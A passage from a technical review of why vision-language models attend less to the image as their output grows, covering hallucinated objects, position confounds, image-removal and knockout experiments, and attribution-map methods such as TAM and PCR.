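| The model drifts towards guessing from language habits | All of them, including words for new visual facts | It should fall |
| The facts are already in the text | Repeated mentions and words that follow from earlier ones | It should hold up |
| Late words are of a less visual kind | Comments and connecting phrases, while object names keep their attention | It should hold up for words that name things |

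Charts are useful for studying drift because each coordinate is a new fact and the kind of text hardly changes throughout the output. Goel and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. On real scatter plots, precision, the percentage of extracted points that matched a real marker, was 10 to 22 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. The models write from left to right, and the right-hand side might have been harder to read, so the researchers mirrored synthetic charts to move the same points from one end of the output to the other. On charts with a single series, precision was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when a model wrote the points late.

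Some outputs stopped matching the chart altogether and continued with a regular grid or a copy of an earlier series. In synthetic charts where this happened, the image's share was lower for these points than for the ones just before them, by 5.8 percentage points. This looks like drift, but the model may have started copying its own text first, which then lowered its attention to the image.

Another of their experiments makes dilution an unlikely cause of the errors. They gave the fine-tuned model between 20 and 200 correct points and had it continue the list. Precision on the next 50 points did not change significantly with the number of points given (p = 0.71). Correct text dilutes attention as much as the model's own text does, so if dilution caused the errors, precision should have fallen as the list grew. The correct points may have helped the model enough to hide some harm from dilution,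 but the result fits better with errors that build on the model's own earlier output.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model comes to rely on the text already written for some of what it first took from the image. In 5,000 captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended more to the image when it first mentioned an object than when it repeated a mention at the same position in the text. Dilution is about the same for both kinds of mention, and both are object names, so neither dilution nor the kind of word explains the gap. Repeated mentions can only come after first ones, so they lower the average attention to the image late in a caption. Sammani and Deligiannis also found that deleting all visual tokens after 200 generated tokens usually reduced accuracy only slightly, although many answers had already ended by then.

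The kind of word also changes, from object names towards commentary. One LLaVA-1.5 caption that Jung and colleagues show starts with a person in a green jacket skiing across a field and ends by saying that the skier adds "a sense of adventure and excitement", although no patch of the photograph depicts excitement. Yang and colleagues average over every token, so more commentary towards the end of a description would lower their averages even if image attention for object names stayed the same. But Zohrabi and colleagues looked only at object words and still saw image attention fall with position.

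These explanations can all apply to the same description. A caption may mention an object again, comment on the mood and then add a chair that isn't in the image. Averaging attention over the whole caption combines all three into one falling curve.

### Does low attention mean that a word is wrong?

The decline interests researchers largely because it appears to be linked to invented objects. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that LLaVA-1.5 gives the image less attention in its middle layers when it names an object that isn't there. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, found a similar pattern in InstructBLIP with a measure that traces each input token's influence through all the layers. Words for invented objects had lower image relevance and lower probabilities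 than words for real ones, and they came later in the description. Their method therefore strengthens attention to the image whenever the model's confidence drops below a threshold.

Their comparison did not control for position, which can produce such a link by itself. Suppose that 20% of an early object word's attention goes to the image if the object is real and 21% if it is invented, and that the figures for late object words are 10% and 11%. Attention to the image is then slightly higher for invented objects at both positions. But if 80% of the real objects and only 20% of the invented ones come early, the averages are 18% for real objects and 13% for invented ones.

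Zohrabi and colleagues found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5. At most positions, the model attended to the image at least as much for words naming invented objects as for words naming real ones, even though its overall average was lower for invented objects. When they also compared first mentions only with first mentions, the difference largely disappeared. Yang and colleagues' figures fit this account. Within the same caption, invented objects came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones, but their image attention was only 0.1% to 9.7% lower.

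Chen, Yang and colleagues compared image attention, as a way to detect invented objects, with a detector that uses only the object's position in the caption. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUC of 0.832, against 0.814 for image attention. Image attention did better in some newer models, with 0.793 against 0.739 in Qwen3-VL-8B, so it may carry some information beyond position there. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, invented objects moved towards the beginning of the caption, and detection from image attention fell to nearly chance.

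In the chart study, the image attention of correct and incorrect points at the same position differed by only 0.1 percentage points (p = 0.50). This result comes from one fine-tuned model, and a model can attend to the right area and still get a coordinate slightly wrong, which is a different mistake from inventing a chair. Together with the caption results, however, it suggests that low attention mostly indicates that a word comes late. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no significant reduction in total image attention for outputs with invented objects.

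However, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that attention scores from before the softmax, which dilution can't affect, still predicted invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. This shows that normalisation isn't the only source of the link between attention and invented objects, but the raw scores could also vary with position.

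### Attention by the role of the word

Averaging by position hides that neighbouring words serve different purposes. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, instead grouped tokens by their role in the answer. They gave four models a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle in text, and asked them to answer with "The fruit in the image is", the fruit's name, and then the solution to the puzzle. They subtracted each input part's average attention to remove constant differences between the parts.

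Image attention peaked when the models wrote the fruit's name and was low when they wrote the solution. Attention to the generated text rose steadily. When the instructions put the puzzle first, the peak in image attention moved to the end of the answer. With two questions about a chart, image attention peaked twice, once for each answer. A late word can therefore draw more attention to the image than an early one if it depends on the picture.

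The researchers tested this with an attention knockout between the image and every later token, either while the model wrote the introductory words or while it wrote the fruit's name. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly:

| Model | No blocking | Blocked during the introductory words | Blocked at the fruit's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 31.1 |
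| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 65.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 69.5 | 28.5 |

Access to the image mattered when the models wrote the fruit's name, but not when they wrote the words before it. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because the models guessed common fruits, such as apples and bananas, and were sometimes right. The Qwen models also sometimes corrected themselves once they could read the image again.

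The timing of attention also mattered in a harder task, in which a caption contradicted the photograph about where two things were and the model had to report both versions. Strengthening attention to the image throughout the answer reduced LLaVA-OneVision 7B's share of fully correct answers from 21.3% to 8.6%. Strengthening it only at the start of the phrase about the image's version, and strengthening attention to the caption at the start of the phrase about the caption's version, raised the share to 49.8%. A method that counters the decline by strengthening attention to the image at every step may therefore make the model worse at producing words that depend on other information.

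The fruit answers had at most 25 tokens, so they show how attention depends on a word's role but not whether the peaks persist over several hundred tokens. The peaks can also spread to the next token. After the model writes "strawberry", that token is the input for the next step, and image attention stays high there even if the next token is a full stop.

### What attention shares cannot settle

The share of attention on the visual tokens measures how much a position reads from them, but not what information it gets. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced each photograph with a blank grey picture and scored the original captions again. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, image attention still separated objects in the original photograph from invented ones almost as well as before. Fazli and colleagues gave InstructBLIP a black picture and found that fewer than 10% of the visual tokens received more than half of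 the total image relevance, so some visual tokens evidently attract attention regardless of what they show.

Even when a large share of attention goes to the image, it can go to the wrong region. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) found that some invented objects depend on a real but misleading region, as the "knife" may have done in the photograph of scissors.

Even a small share of attention can be decisive, because attention multiplies each weight by a value vector. Suppose 5% of a head's attention goes to visual tokens whose values would raise the logit of "horse" by 40 at full weight, and 60% goes to text tokens whose values would raise it by 0.5. The image then adds 2 to the logit, and the text adds only 0.3.

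The share also leaves out visual information that arrives through the prompt and the earlier words. *AdaIAT* (2026) tries to reduce invented objects by increasing attention to the generated text, on the grounds that this text holds a condensed version of the relevant visual information. IKOD has the same aim but shifts attention in the opposite direction. Attention shares can't show which method is right about a particular word, because the word can have the same low share whether it takes a fact about the image from the text or is a guess from language habits. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the image or the earlier text and see whether the word's probability changes.

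## Do later words rely on visual facts already written down?

A description mentions a red bus in its first sentence and calls the bus red again near the end. To find out where the second "red" comes from, a researcher removes the image, the first "red", or both, and scores the second "red" each time. In this invented example, its probabilities are:

| | First "red" kept | First "red" removed |
|---|---|---|
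| Image kept | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Image removed | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Removing only the image lowers the probability by 0.05, which is the image's direct effect because the earlier text stays the same. But the model probably wrote the first "red" because of the image. If removing the image also removes the first "red", the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, so the total effect is 0.80.

In general, let $x(I)$ be the text that the model writes before the word $w$ when it has the image $I$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for a missing image. Leaving out the prompt, the two effects are

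$$\text{direct} = p(w \mid I, x(I)) - p(w \mid \varnothing, x(I)),$$

$$\text{total} = p(w \mid I, x(I)) - p(w \mid \varnothing, x(\varnothing)).$$

Scoring a fixed text gives the direct effect, because teacher forcing keeps $x(I)$ the same when the image changes. If a researcher covers parts of the photograph and rescores the same description, the map for the second "red" will be faint even over the bus. The faint map correctly reflects how little the image adds at that step, but it doesn't show that the colour came from somewhere other than the image.

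Without the image, the first "red" adds 0.75, the difference between the two effects. With the image, it adds only 0.20. Either source can largely replace the other, so each looks unimportant when the researcher removes it alone. The separate losses of 0.05 and 0.20 add up to 0.25, but removing both causes a loss of 0.80.

We can also use the four numbers to measure how far the text has replaced the image. The image adds 0.60 (0.70 − 0.10) when the text lacks the first "red" but only 0.05 when the text contains it, so writing the word down reduces the image's later contribution by 0.55.

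### What regenerating the text adds and confuses

The alternative to a fixed text is to let the model write a new description without the image. The first "red" can then disappear, so the comparison includes the image's influence through the earlier text. But the new description may be about something else and have no place to score a second "red". Ending every version with the same unfinished sentence, such as "The colour of the bus is", solves this problem but reveals that there is a bus.

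The result also depends on what the model writes without an image. If the first "red" still appears in 30% of those descriptions, the average probability of the later "red" is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.325, and the total effect is 0.575 instead of 0.80. This may be the right measure of the image's overall effect. But the new descriptions also differ in length, order and subject, so the drop in probability can't be attributed to the missing "red" alone.

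Editing the text gives more control. A researcher could replace the first "red" with "large", keep every other word, and score the later "red" with and without the image. This fills the right-hand column of the table without a new description. The edit removes only one clue, though. If the description also mentions London, the model may still predict the colour from that.

"Removing the image" can mean two things. The software can reprocess the whole description without the photograph, so that the earlier words' keys and values contain nothing from it. Or it can hide the visual tokens only from the later word and keep the earlier keys and values, which the model computed with the photograph available. In the second case, the tokens for "bus" could carry information about the colour even if the text never mentions it.

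### One fact stated, another left out

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, studied assistants that process an image once and then answer questions about it over many turns. To save memory, some systems delete the visual entries in the KV cache that receive little attention. In the paper's opening example, the first question is about what is on a table, so the software keeps the entries for a red mug and deletes those for a clock. Two turns later, the user asks for the time, but no earlier answer mentioned the clock, and its visual entries are gone.

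The researchers measured how far earlier answers can replace the image with the same four-way comparison as in the bus example. With $L$ for the average negative log-probability of the next answer's tokens, $V$ for the image's cached entries and $A$ for those of the assistant's earlier answers, they computed

$$L(\text{without } V \text{ and } A) - L(\text{without } V) - L(\text{without } A) + L(\text{with both}).$$

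For the second "red", this gives 2.30 − 0.16 − 0.36 + 0.11 = 1.89 nats. A positive value means the two sources overlap. In VisDial, a collection of ten-question dialogues about photographs, the value was 0.164 and 0.049 at two earlier points and −0.115 at a later one, so the overlap did not grow steadily with each answer. These averages also don't show which facts the answers already supplied, and the caption that comes with every VisDial photograph stayed visible throughout.

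Chen and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on 80 images, separate from the 22 they used in a pilot. Each image contained two facts. The assistant's earlier reply stated one and left out the other, and they kept the replies equal in length. They asked about each fact separately. For each fact, they varied whether the reply stated it, whether the model had access to the image while processing the reply, and whether it had access when answering the later question. They recomputed the text's keys and values for every combination.

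The score was the margin between the correct answer and a foil. As controls, the researchers used 160 invented words, which the model could copy from the text but could not find in the image.

Without the statement, the later answers depended on the image, and removing the image lowered the margin by 1.778 nats after adjustment for the invented words. When the model no longer had the image, stating the fact raised the margin by 3.874 nats. For a one-token answer, that rise would multiply the correct answer's probability relative to the foil's by about 48. Stating the fact also reduced the later value of the image by 2.215 nats (95% interval, 1.853 to 2.579), and the value fell for 79 of the 80 images. This reduction corresponds to the 1.89 nats in the bus example.

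There was no reliable evidence that the assistant's words stored the unstated fact. If they had, having the image while processing the reply should have helped the model choose the right answer later, when the image was gone. The estimated effect was instead negative, at −0.177 (−0.321 to −0.035). A second model, Idefics3-8B, gave the same result.

In this experiment, the researchers chose which fact the reply stated, so the fact's prominence in the image can't explain the difference. But the replies were artificial. In a follow-up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote its own description of each image. The researchers froze the text and labelled which facts it mentioned before scoring anything. The mentioned facts raised the margin by 3.336 without the image and reduced the image's later value by 2.898 (2.248 to 3.582).

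The cut also appeared in Idefics3, where it was 3.801 for mentioned facts and 0.258 for unmentioned ones. But only Qwen showed a stable rise in the probability of the correct answer. A margin can grow because the foil becomes less likely, so the Idefics3 result is weaker evidence that the text would make the model write the right word. The comparison between mentioned and unmentioned facts is only descriptive, because a model may mention facts that are easier to recognise.

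In 200 VisDial dialogues, attention during the first question did not help predict which image regions would matter later. The rank correlation between a region's attention and its later usefulness was −0.10, and keeping the most attended regions hurt later answers more than keeping random ones. Low attention to a region is therefore poor evidence that its facts are already in the text.

Most of these measurements use teacher forcing. In the 516 dialogues that depended most on the image, the researchers also let the model write its own answers. On later questions, 53.1% of the answers matched the reference exactly with the full cache, compared with 46.0–51.4% when one of five methods had cut the visual entries to a quarter. In the worst cases the researchers read, the model typically denied that something in the picture was there.

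### Before and after the model writes the facts

A description states facts as it goes along, so how much the image adds should change within a single text. Osaka and colleagues tested this with pictures of coloured shapes. The model first had to name the quadrant that contained a unique object, such as the only red triangle, and then count the objects of another colour in that quadrant. The first answer, "lower right", was correct but included none of the colours needed for the count.

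The first experiment used text supplied from outside. When a description listed every object's colour, blocking access to the image during the second answer caused almost no loss. A description without the colours did not have this effect, and neither did unrelated text of the same length.

They also compared two earlier replies of 95 tokens each. One said that the quadrant contained "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square", while the other replaced each colour with "visible". Only the reply with the colours protected the model from the knockout, so the protection came from the stated colours rather than the amount of text.

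The comparison of supplied descriptions also worked on photographs from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, although the full description there contained the answer. InternVL3-14B, the second model in the study, showed the same pattern for single questions and for the two replies, but the supplied descriptions affected its follow-up counts less.

The next test used colours that the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote itself while reasoning towards the count. Blocking the image just before the model wrote the first relevant colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while blocking it after the text contained enough colours to determine the count lowered accuracy by 0.0 points. The pattern was the same for the 85 images where the model's text reached both points.

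Comparing answers at a fixed position in the text hides this difference, because after 64 tokens some answers had stated the colours and others had not. Blocking the image from then on left all 42 correct answers that had stated the colours correct. Among the answers with no useful colour information, the number of correct ones fell from 27 to 23. When the question's tokens also had no access to the image, it fell from 62 to 29.

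A knockout could also reduce accuracy just by disturbing the model. To check this, the researchers replaced the image's keys and values with those from an altered picture, with objects recoloured to change the correct count. They left the text's keys and values unchanged. The swap moved the model's answers towards the altered picture's count when made before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. Recolouring an object outside the relevant quadrant hardly changed accuracy, so inserting states from another picture did not by itself explain the result.

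Unlike Chen and colleagues' experiment, these comparisons can't show that writing the colours caused the change, because by the later position the model had also processed more tokens and may already have selected an answer. The researchers labelled the two positions using the known colours in the synthetic scenes, and they developed their labelling rule on the same images. They have shown the change only in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

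### The same words with different hidden states

Besides the words already written, the question's tokens can also hold visual facts in their hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes keys and values. Two runs with exactly the same words can therefore contain different information about the image.

Osaka and colleagues tested this by taking the first 64 tokens of an answer and replaying them under two conditions. In one, the tokens of the current question could attend to the image. In the other, they couldn't, although the answer tokens still could. The software recomputed the hidden states of the question and the 64 tokens each time. From token 65, the model continued freely, either with the image or with a knockout:

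| Source of the 64 tokens | Could the question read the image in the replay? | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy with the knockout | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in which the question could read the image | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Same run | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Run in which the question could not read the image | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Same run | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

In the first two rows, the visible words are identical, but the later loss is 6 points with access for the question and 14 without it, a difference of 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15). In the last two rows, the losses are 16 and 36, a difference of 20 points (95% interval 9 to 31). So the words alone did not determine how much the model still relied on the image.

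The source of the text also mattered. Some of the 64-token texts contained enough colours to answer the question, but none of those from runs without access for the question did. This may be why the losses are larger in the last two rows.

A natural explanation is that the question's tokens had stored some of the colours. The experiment doesn't show which hidden states were responsible, and the continuations could also diverge after token 64. The 33% in the last row is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer, since there were three possible counts. Of the 67 errors behind that figure, 43 were answers that the quadrant held only the object from the first question, so the loss of 36 points partly reflects one recurring mistake. Osaka and colleagues have not shown that the replay result holds for InternVL3.

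Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different answers. They then copied the hidden states of the question's tokens from one run into the other, leaving the visual tokens unchanged. The question's wording was the same in both runs, so any change in the answer had to come from visual information in the copied states.

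The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-VL-4B that followed the copied text states instead of the image:

| Question | Synthetic shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91.4% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

Object names came directly from the visual tokens, while spatial relations came through the question's tokens. The route for an object's position depended on the kind of image. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object recognition also began to use the text route.

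Timing may explain why these results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who found no trace of unstated facts. In the other two studies, the question asked for the fact that its tokens might store. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the assistant finished its reply before anyone asked about the other fact, so storing it there would have served little purpose. A request such as "Describe the image" names no particular fact, and these experiments don't show which facts its tokens would store.

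Salazar and colleagues also found that the text route can act as a backup. When they blocked the direct route during object recognition, the model kept its accuracy by using the question's tokens, which it had not relied on before. A small loss after a knockout therefore shows that the model can work without direct access, but it may still use that access when it is available.

This makes the zero loss after the colours in the study by Osaka and colleagues harder to interpret. Their swap of image states helps because it leaves the direct route open and changes only what the model can read there. The answers no longer followed the altered image, so the model was probably not taking the colours from it at that point. But the text then conflicted with the altered image, and the model may have read both and answered from the text.

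### Taking the image away partway through an answer

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the image at different stages of the long answers that QVQ, a 72-billion-parameter model, gave to mathematical questions about pictures. They drew the questions from MathVista, first excluding the 30.9% that the model could answer from the question's text alone. They then divided each chain of reasoning into eight parts, kept the text up to one of the cuts, and let the model finish without the image.

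Halfway through its reasoning, the model could answer almost as well from the text it had already written as it could with the image. Accuracy was 40.9% when the image was removed at that point, compared with 43.1% normally. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%. The researchers cleared the cache and supplied the kept reasoning as a new prompt, so the model could not draw on hidden states it had computed with the image.

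Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and see it as a weakness, because a model that relies on its own text can carry an early mistake forward. But the loss would also be small if the first half of the reasoning had correctly stated everything the second half needed, so a small loss alone doesn't show that the forgetting is harmful.

Using 300 questions from each benchmark, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, deleted the image's keys and values after 20 to 300 generated tokens but kept those of the text. Early deletion clearly reduced accuracy, while deletion after about 200 tokens had almost no effect. They suggest that the text's hidden states had absorbed the visual information by then. But their experiment kept both the words and their hidden states, so it doesn't show which of the two the model used.

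Another test in the same paper also suggests that the written words matter. A separate language model read the question and the written reasoning but did not see the image. On 250 examples, it chose the correct answer 76.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the vision-language models. But such reasoning often ends with a conclusion, which the language model could repeat without using any visual facts in the text.

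The later study by Sammani and Deligiannis covers eight models and shows how much the result depends on the task. For Qwen3-VL-32B, accuracy in per cent was:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Removed after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (logic puzzles) | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
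| MMStar (mixed questions) | 62.3 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

On the logic puzzles, removing the image after 50 tokens lowered scores by almost 24 points, and removing it after 300 tokens still lowered them by 4 points. On HallusionBench, removing it after 50 tokens lowered scores by only 1.5 points. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that mathematical and logical problems need continued access to the image because the model refers back to it in intermediate steps. There is no single token count after which a model no longer needs the image.

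Models can also keep the same accuracy but generate more text. Some wrote longer answers after losing the image, perhaps to make up for the missing information. The researchers therefore counted the saving for those answers as zero when they averaged the share of prompt tokens saved by the deletion.

### When the text and the image disagree

Removing the image shows whether the written text is enough, but not what happens when the text conflicts with an image that is still there. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, using 800 pairs of similar images that had different correct answers. After a model reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in the other, kept the reasoning, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" before the model continued.

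The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, was right about the second image 88.8% of the time when it started afresh, but only 34.1% of the time when its reasoning about the first image was left in place. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of that reasoning. The accuracy of the version without long reasoning fell from 81.1% to 61.3%.

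Replacing the image is like changing the red bus to a blue one while the text still calls it red. When the user asked the model in a separate message to look again, its accuracy rose from 34.1% to 85.4%, so it could have used the new image. The sentence in the model's own reasoning did not have that effect. In the smaller 8B thinking model, doubling the attention weights on the visual tokens raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so part of the problem was too little attention to the new image.

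The kept reasoning contained conclusions as well as visual facts, so a model that repeated its old answer may have relied on the conclusion without using any particular fact about the image. An experiment could separate the two by changing a single stated colour and leaving out the conclusion. Still, the results show that a low direct effect can come with a harmful dependence on the text. In the bus example, the second "red" would stay likely even if the first were wrong.

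### From answers to descriptions

Nearly all these experiments use questions with a correct answer, so at some point the text can contain everything the model needs. A description may never reach that point. In "The horse is eating from a blue bucket", the bucket comes late, but nothing earlier in the sentence indicates that it is there. Removing the image would probably make words for new objects harder to predict, but not repeated mentions, however long the text already is.

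Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* They removed the visual tokens after a chosen layer of the model, rather than after a chosen number of words. One-token multiple-choice answers held up fairly well, but captions changed sharply when the tokens were removed at an early layer, and approached the originals only when the tokens stayed available through later layers. The researchers measured similarity to the model's original caption, so some of the change may have been harmless rewording. Even so, results for short answers are a poor guide to how long the model needs the image when it writes a caption.

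Chen and colleagues came closest to the situation here when they used model-written descriptions, but they tested the facts with later questions, not with later words of the same description. A more direct test would compare late words that repeat a fact with late words at similar positions that introduce one. For each word that repeats a fact, the test would use the four conditions from the bus example, with the earlier mention removed from the edited text. A new fact has no earlier mention to remove, so scores with and without the image would be enough.

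A word repeated late in a description often has a probability close to 1, so its score should be its margin over a plausible foil, such as "red" over "blue". Scoring the text once with the original hidden states and once with recomputed ones would also show whether the later word depends on the earlier words themselves or on visual information in their hidden states.

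## Should the influence of earlier words be subtracted or traced back to the image?

Suppose a model has written that a grey horse stands beside a fence, and then calls the horse "the animal". The earlier words help to predict "animal", so anyone making a map for it has to decide how to treat them. Subtraction removes the earlier words' maps from the map for "animal". Tracing estimates how much each earlier word contributed and assigns that contribution to the image regions behind that word.

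### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

The Token Activation Map (TAM) of Li and colleagues uses subtraction. It starts by projecting the visual tokens onto the vocabulary. If $v_i$ is the final vector of visual token $i$ and $o_c$ is the output vector for word $c$, the raw map for the word is

$$A_c[i] = \max(0,\; v_i \cdot o_c).$$

TAM computes a raw map for every token in the prompt and in the description so far. It then gives each earlier token $k$ a relevance $r_k$, which is the target word's score at that token's position in the text, counting negative scores as zero. An earlier copy of the target word gets a relevance of zero. With $A$ for the target's raw map, the remaining steps are

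$$E = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad s = \frac{A \cdot E}{E \cdot E}, \qquad \bar A = A - sE.$$

The interference map $E$ is an average of the earlier maps, weighted by relevance. The factor $s$ scales $E$ to fit the target's map by least squares, and $\bar A$ is the corrected map.

In an invented example, the caption is "A plate on a white cloth with a fork", and only "plate" and "white" have any relevance to "fork":

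| Map | Fork region | Plate region | Cloth region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map for "plate" (relevance 3) | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Raw map for "white" (relevance 1) | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Interference map | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Raw map for "fork" | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Map for "fork" after subtraction ($s = 0.5$) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

TAM then smooths the result with a filter that sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and gives the most weight to those near the median. This removes isolated bright cells. Finally, TAM sets negative values to zero.

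Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but the method runs the model once and then does arithmetic on the maps, without any intervention.

They tested the parts separately on COCO captions by Qwen2-VL-2B. Subtraction alone raised Obj-IoU, which measures overlap with the named object, from 21.2 to 22.4. The filter alone raised it to 24.8, and the two together raised it to 27.4. Subtraction had a much larger effect on Func-IoU, raising it from 51.9 to 69.0. Func-IoU is higher when the maps for function words are emptier, so this is an improvement only if function words don't draw on the image, which other researchers dispute.

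### Overlap that exists before the text does

Li and colleagues attribute the overlap between maps to earlier words in the text. In their data, words more closely related in the text had more similar maps. But because of the causal mask, the raw map for "fork" would cover the plate even if the model had never written "plate".

The overlap must come from elsewhere. Visual tokens mix information from neighbouring patches, and related words may have similar output vectors. The subtraction can correct for both, but it doesn't measure how much the model relied on its earlier text when it wrote "fork".

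The same applies to an example in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026). If a caption mentions a horse and then its rider, the raw map for "rider" tends to spread onto the horse. The paper attributes this to the hidden state that produced "rider", which still carries information about "horse". But the raw map doesn't use that hidden state, so the spread must already be in the visual tokens or the output vectors.

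Word order also affects the result, even when the photograph and the raw maps are the same. In "A plate with a fork", TAM corrects the map for "fork" using "plate". In "A fork beside a plate", it corrects the map for "plate" using "fork" and leaves the overlap in the map for "fork".

### Choosing which words to subtract

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, keep the weighted average and the least-squares fit but choose the weights by almost the opposite rule. Their method, predictive context residualization (PCR), compares the model's 50 most likely words at an earlier step with its 50 most likely words at the target's step. The measure is rank-biased overlap:

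$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\, \frac{\text{number of words shared by the two top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}, \qquad p = 0.8.$$

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is close to 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common, and agreement near the top counts most. The weight of an earlier token is proportional to $1 - \mathrm{RBO}$, so steps with dissimilar predictions contribute more to the interference map.

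When PCR explains "animal", the step that produced "horse" probably has a similar list of predicted words, including other animals, so it gets a low weight. A step that produced a preposition gets a high weight. TAM would probably give "horse" a high weight because it is related to "animal". Liang and colleagues argue that a step with dissimilar predictions is less likely to share the target's evidence, so its map is safer to subtract.

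They compared the weightings on the same captions, with the same filter:

| Weights for the earlier maps | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| Equal weights | 27.8 | 49.9 | 35.7 |
| TAM (related words count more) | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| PCR (dissimilar steps count more) | 27.1 | 91.4 | 41.8 |

For object words, the choice of weights made almost no difference, and equal weights did slightly better than either TAM or PCR. The higher combined scores come entirely from emptier maps for function words. ERCR, a separate step in the full method, did help with objects. It averages maps computed for the image at three sizes, which raised Obj-IoU to 29.4 and the combined score to 44.5.

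Liang and colleagues also used teacher forcing to test whether the highlighted regions affect the word's probability. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the top 10% of the map for an object word lowered its log-probability by 0.87 nats with the raw map, 0.94 with TAM and 1.21 with ERCR. On InternVL2.5-8B, the figures were 0.12, 1.07 and 1.24.

These results are better evidence for TAM than its overlap scores, because they involve changing the image. But they don't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the filter, and the captions were one sentence long, so few of the object words are likely to have referred to something already described.

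### When subtraction removes real evidence

The least-squares fit has a consequence that holds for any choice of weights. Before filtering and clipping, the corrected map satisfies

$$\sum_i \bar A[i]\, E[i] = 0.$$

The corrected map averages zero when each region is weighted in proportion to its brightness in the interference map. An object that dominates the interference map therefore cannot stay bright in the corrected one. This is right for the fork example, where the plate should disappear, but wrong when a later word refers to something the text has already named.

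Suppose the raw map for "animal" has 8 on the horse and 2 on the fence, while the map for "horse" has 8 on the horse and 0 on the fence. If "horse" is the only relevant earlier word, $s$ is 1 and the corrected map has 0 on the horse and 2 on the fence. After rescaling, the fence appears to be the only evidence for "animal".

TAM's exemption protects a second "horse" but not "animal", "it" or "horses". PCR gives "horse" a low weight, which helps with near-synonyms. But the map for "grey" also highlights the horse, and the model's likely words at that step were probably colours. PCR would therefore give "grey" a high weight and could still remove the horse from the map for "animal".

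Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the interference map may contain useful evidence when two words share a region. Their analysis shows that the subtraction leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the true evidence's length, where $\rho$ is the cosine between that evidence and the interference map. For $\rho = 0.9$, that is 44%.

Across 479 object words with known outlines, PCR kept an average of 42% of the map's total value inside the object and 17% of the value outside it. The object stood out about 2.5 times as much as before but lost more than half of its signal. The average combines new objects with ones the caption had already mentioned, for which the loss should be greatest.

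Subtraction can also remove evidence when the two words name different things. A model may rely on the horse to write "rider" instead of "man". Removing the horse from the map for "rider" gives a cleaner outline of the person but hides why the model used that word.

Fanelli and colleagues used TAM on longer texts. They asked Qwen2-VL-2B to describe the content and style of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt in up to 256 tokens each. A separate language model sorted 12,878 phrases into five categories. The researchers measured how evenly each phrase's map was spread, on a scale where 1 means completely even. The averages were 0.953 for visible objects, 0.965 for style and 0.968 for mood. The brightest tenth of the cells held 30% of the total for objects and 26% for both style and mood.

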